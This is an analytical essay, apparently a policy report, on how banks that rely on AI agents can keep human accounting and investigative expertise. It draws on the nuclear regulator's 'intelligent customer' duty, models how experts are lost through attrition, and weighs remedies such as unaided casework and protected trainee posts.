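Operators of nuclear sites have long had to retain knowledge of work that contractors do. A British site operator may hire contractors to design equipment or analyse its safety, but the operator remains responsible. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) therefore expects it to be an "intelligent customer". The operator must know what work it needs and why, specify it, supervise it and review the result technically before accepting it. Its own staff don't need to be able to do everything the contractor does.

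The UK Atomic Energy Authority, which operated the Dounreay nuclear site in the north of Scotland, contracted out much of its work in the 1990s. When regulators audited the site in 1998, they found that contracting out had weakened the Authority's management and technical base so much that it was poorly placed to decommission the site.

Inspectors can test the duty in several ways. A condition of the site licence requires operators to keep enough suitable staff and to assess any change to the organisation that could affect safety. Operators therefore maintain a "nuclear baseline", which records the posts and skills they need and who holds them. Inspectors can compare this record with the people on site, look for skills that only one person has, and ask who would succeed that person. They can also follow a contractor's work from specification to acceptance and question the staff who approved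 it.

A bank could apply the same idea to an AI agent. The last row of the table goes beyond the nuclear duty, but the accounting firm studied by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues shows why it may be needed.

| What the bank must be able to do | With the accounting agent | How an inspector could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the work | An accountant decides which documents the agent must open and which assumptions it must state | Ask the accountant to justify each choice |
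| Question the work | An accountant can challenge a finding using the original documents | Give the accountant a file with a seeded error |
| Accept or reject the work | An accountant decides whether a new version is good enough to use | Ask for an example of a version that the bank rejected or delayed, and the reasons |
| Manage without the agent | Accountants can finish urgent files themselves | Turn the agent off for a day and compare the work |

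Similarly, British financial rules generally require firms that outsource important functions to retain the expertise to supervise them, though whether a particular agent counts as outsourcing depends on how the firm obtains and uses it. The nuclear version of this principle is useful because it adds a list of posts and a way to inspect them.

A bad loan is less serious than a nuclear accident, which is a good argument for letting a bank pay to protect fewer skills than a nuclear plant does. The bank might test its expertise in large business loans every year and rely on outside help for small overdrafts.

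The comparison may also be too optimistic. A nuclear operator that loses its own engineers can try to hire some from a contractor. If AI agents do the junior work at every bank and accounting firm, there may be fewer experienced accountants for anyone to hire.

### Twenty experts and six years

A bank can lose most of its experts without making anyone redundant. Suppose it has 20 accountants and investigators, stops recruiting and loses a tenth of the remaining experts each year. After six years, it has 20 × 0.9⁶, or about 11. If it then starts recruiting and each recruit needs six years of training, the first ones will not qualify until year 12. By then, only about six of the original experts will be left.

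| Share who leave each year | Experts left after six years | Experts left after 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 11 |
| 10% | 11 | 6 |
| 15% | 8 | 3 |

To keep 20 experts, the bank must replace the two who leave each year. If 10% of trainees also leave each year, only about 53% will complete six years of training. The bank therefore has to hire nearly four trainees a year and will have about 18 at any time. If training took three years, it would need only about seven.

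Training may be getting longer, however. The Financial Services Skills Commission reports that junior staff are taking longer to become fully competent because jobs are more complex and AI now does some of the work they used to learn from. Junior accountants traditionally started by entering data and reconciling accounts, then prepared simple statements, and later moved on to work that needed more judgement.

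A loss rate of 10% is also realistic. The Commission estimates that 452,000 of the sector's 784,000 highly skilled workers will leave it by 2035. About 125,000 will retire, 47,000 will stop working for other reasons, and 280,000 will move to other sectors. That is equivalent to losing 8 or 9% a year. A single bank could lose people faster, because these figures leave out those who move to a rival.

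Cutting recruitment does little visible harm at first. A bank that stops hiring trainees saves their salaries immediately and still has 18 of its 20 experts a year later. The agents may also make those 18 more productive, so the managers who stopped the hiring could have left their posts before anyone notices a shortage.

### Ways to keep the expertise

Before spending money to preserve a skill, the bank should ask whether it would need that skill to find an agent's mistake, judge a new version or keep working during a failure. It needs people who can tell when an invoice looks wrong, but probably not people who can copy invoices into a ledger quickly. However, junior staff may have learned to recognise suspicious invoices by copying thousands of ordinary ones, so the bank may need to keep some obsolete work as training.

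*Unaided casework* is the cheapest way to keep existing experts in practice. An accountant works through a file before seeing the agent's report, then compares their own conclusions with the agent's. If the accountant doesn't know the first reviewer's decision either, the exercise also serves as the blind second review that the bank needs anyway.

The routine sampling in the earlier cost example would provide only about 40 hours of this work a month, or two hours for each of 20 experts. No study cited here shows whether that is enough to maintain a skill. If the bank gave each expert half a day a week, this would take a tenth of their time, equivalent to two full-time posts. It could start with this amount and use seeded errors to test whether the experts maintain their performance without AI.

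*Rotation* moves people between fields for a few months. A lender who has worked with the accountants should ask them better questions, and an investigator who has worked in lending may realise that a shared director is worth mentioning. But a few months is too short to train a lender as an accountant, and the bank loses an accountant's work while that person is away, so rotation is mainly useful for training reviewers.

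*Protected junior posts* are the only remedy here that produces new experts inside the bank. The Skills Compact, which HM Treasury describes as an industry-led agreement launched on 13 July 2026, asks firms to maintain or expand structured routes for new talent and to publish their progress each year. This would help preserve the number of junior posts, but a firm could meet the commitment by hiring data scientists, or by hiring junior accountants who only approve an agent's work.

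The bank would therefore have to protect the work as well as the post. Trainees could do their first few hundred reconciliations without AI and later use it for feedback and explanations. They would be slower than an agent throughout, so the bank should count the extra time as a training cost. Otherwise their managers will be under pressure to let the agent do the work.

The way a team measures performance can cause the same problem. EY's *How banks can redesign financial crime prevention for AI at scale* notes that many financial-crime teams count the alerts and cases they close, which is a poor measure of the quality of their decisions. It proposes new roles for investigators who work with AI and for people who monitor models, but it does not suggest that anyone regularly investigate without AI. A bank that followed this advice could keep its current investigators' expertise without giving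 new investigators a way to develop their own.

*Shared or external experts* suit small banks, which may not have enough files to keep a full team busy. Several banks could share a forensic accountant, or a single bank could keep an accounting firm on call. An outsider may also question assumptions that the bank's own staff no longer notice.

These experts might be unavailable when the bank needs them most, for example if a widely used agent has a fault and many banks turn to the same firm at once. Their firms face the same problem of training juniors. The Financial Services Skills Commission cites a study in which job advertisements for people with up to two years' experience fell by 24% across global financial services, and by 43% for auditors at that level. The fall may have causes other than AI, but it would still reduce the future supply of experts.

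A small bank with two accountants, each with a 10% chance of leaving in any year, has about a 22% chance of losing both within six years if it replaces neither. It should therefore agree terms with an outside firm while the accountants are still there, because they can explain the bank's products to the firm, test it on a few old files and judge its answers.
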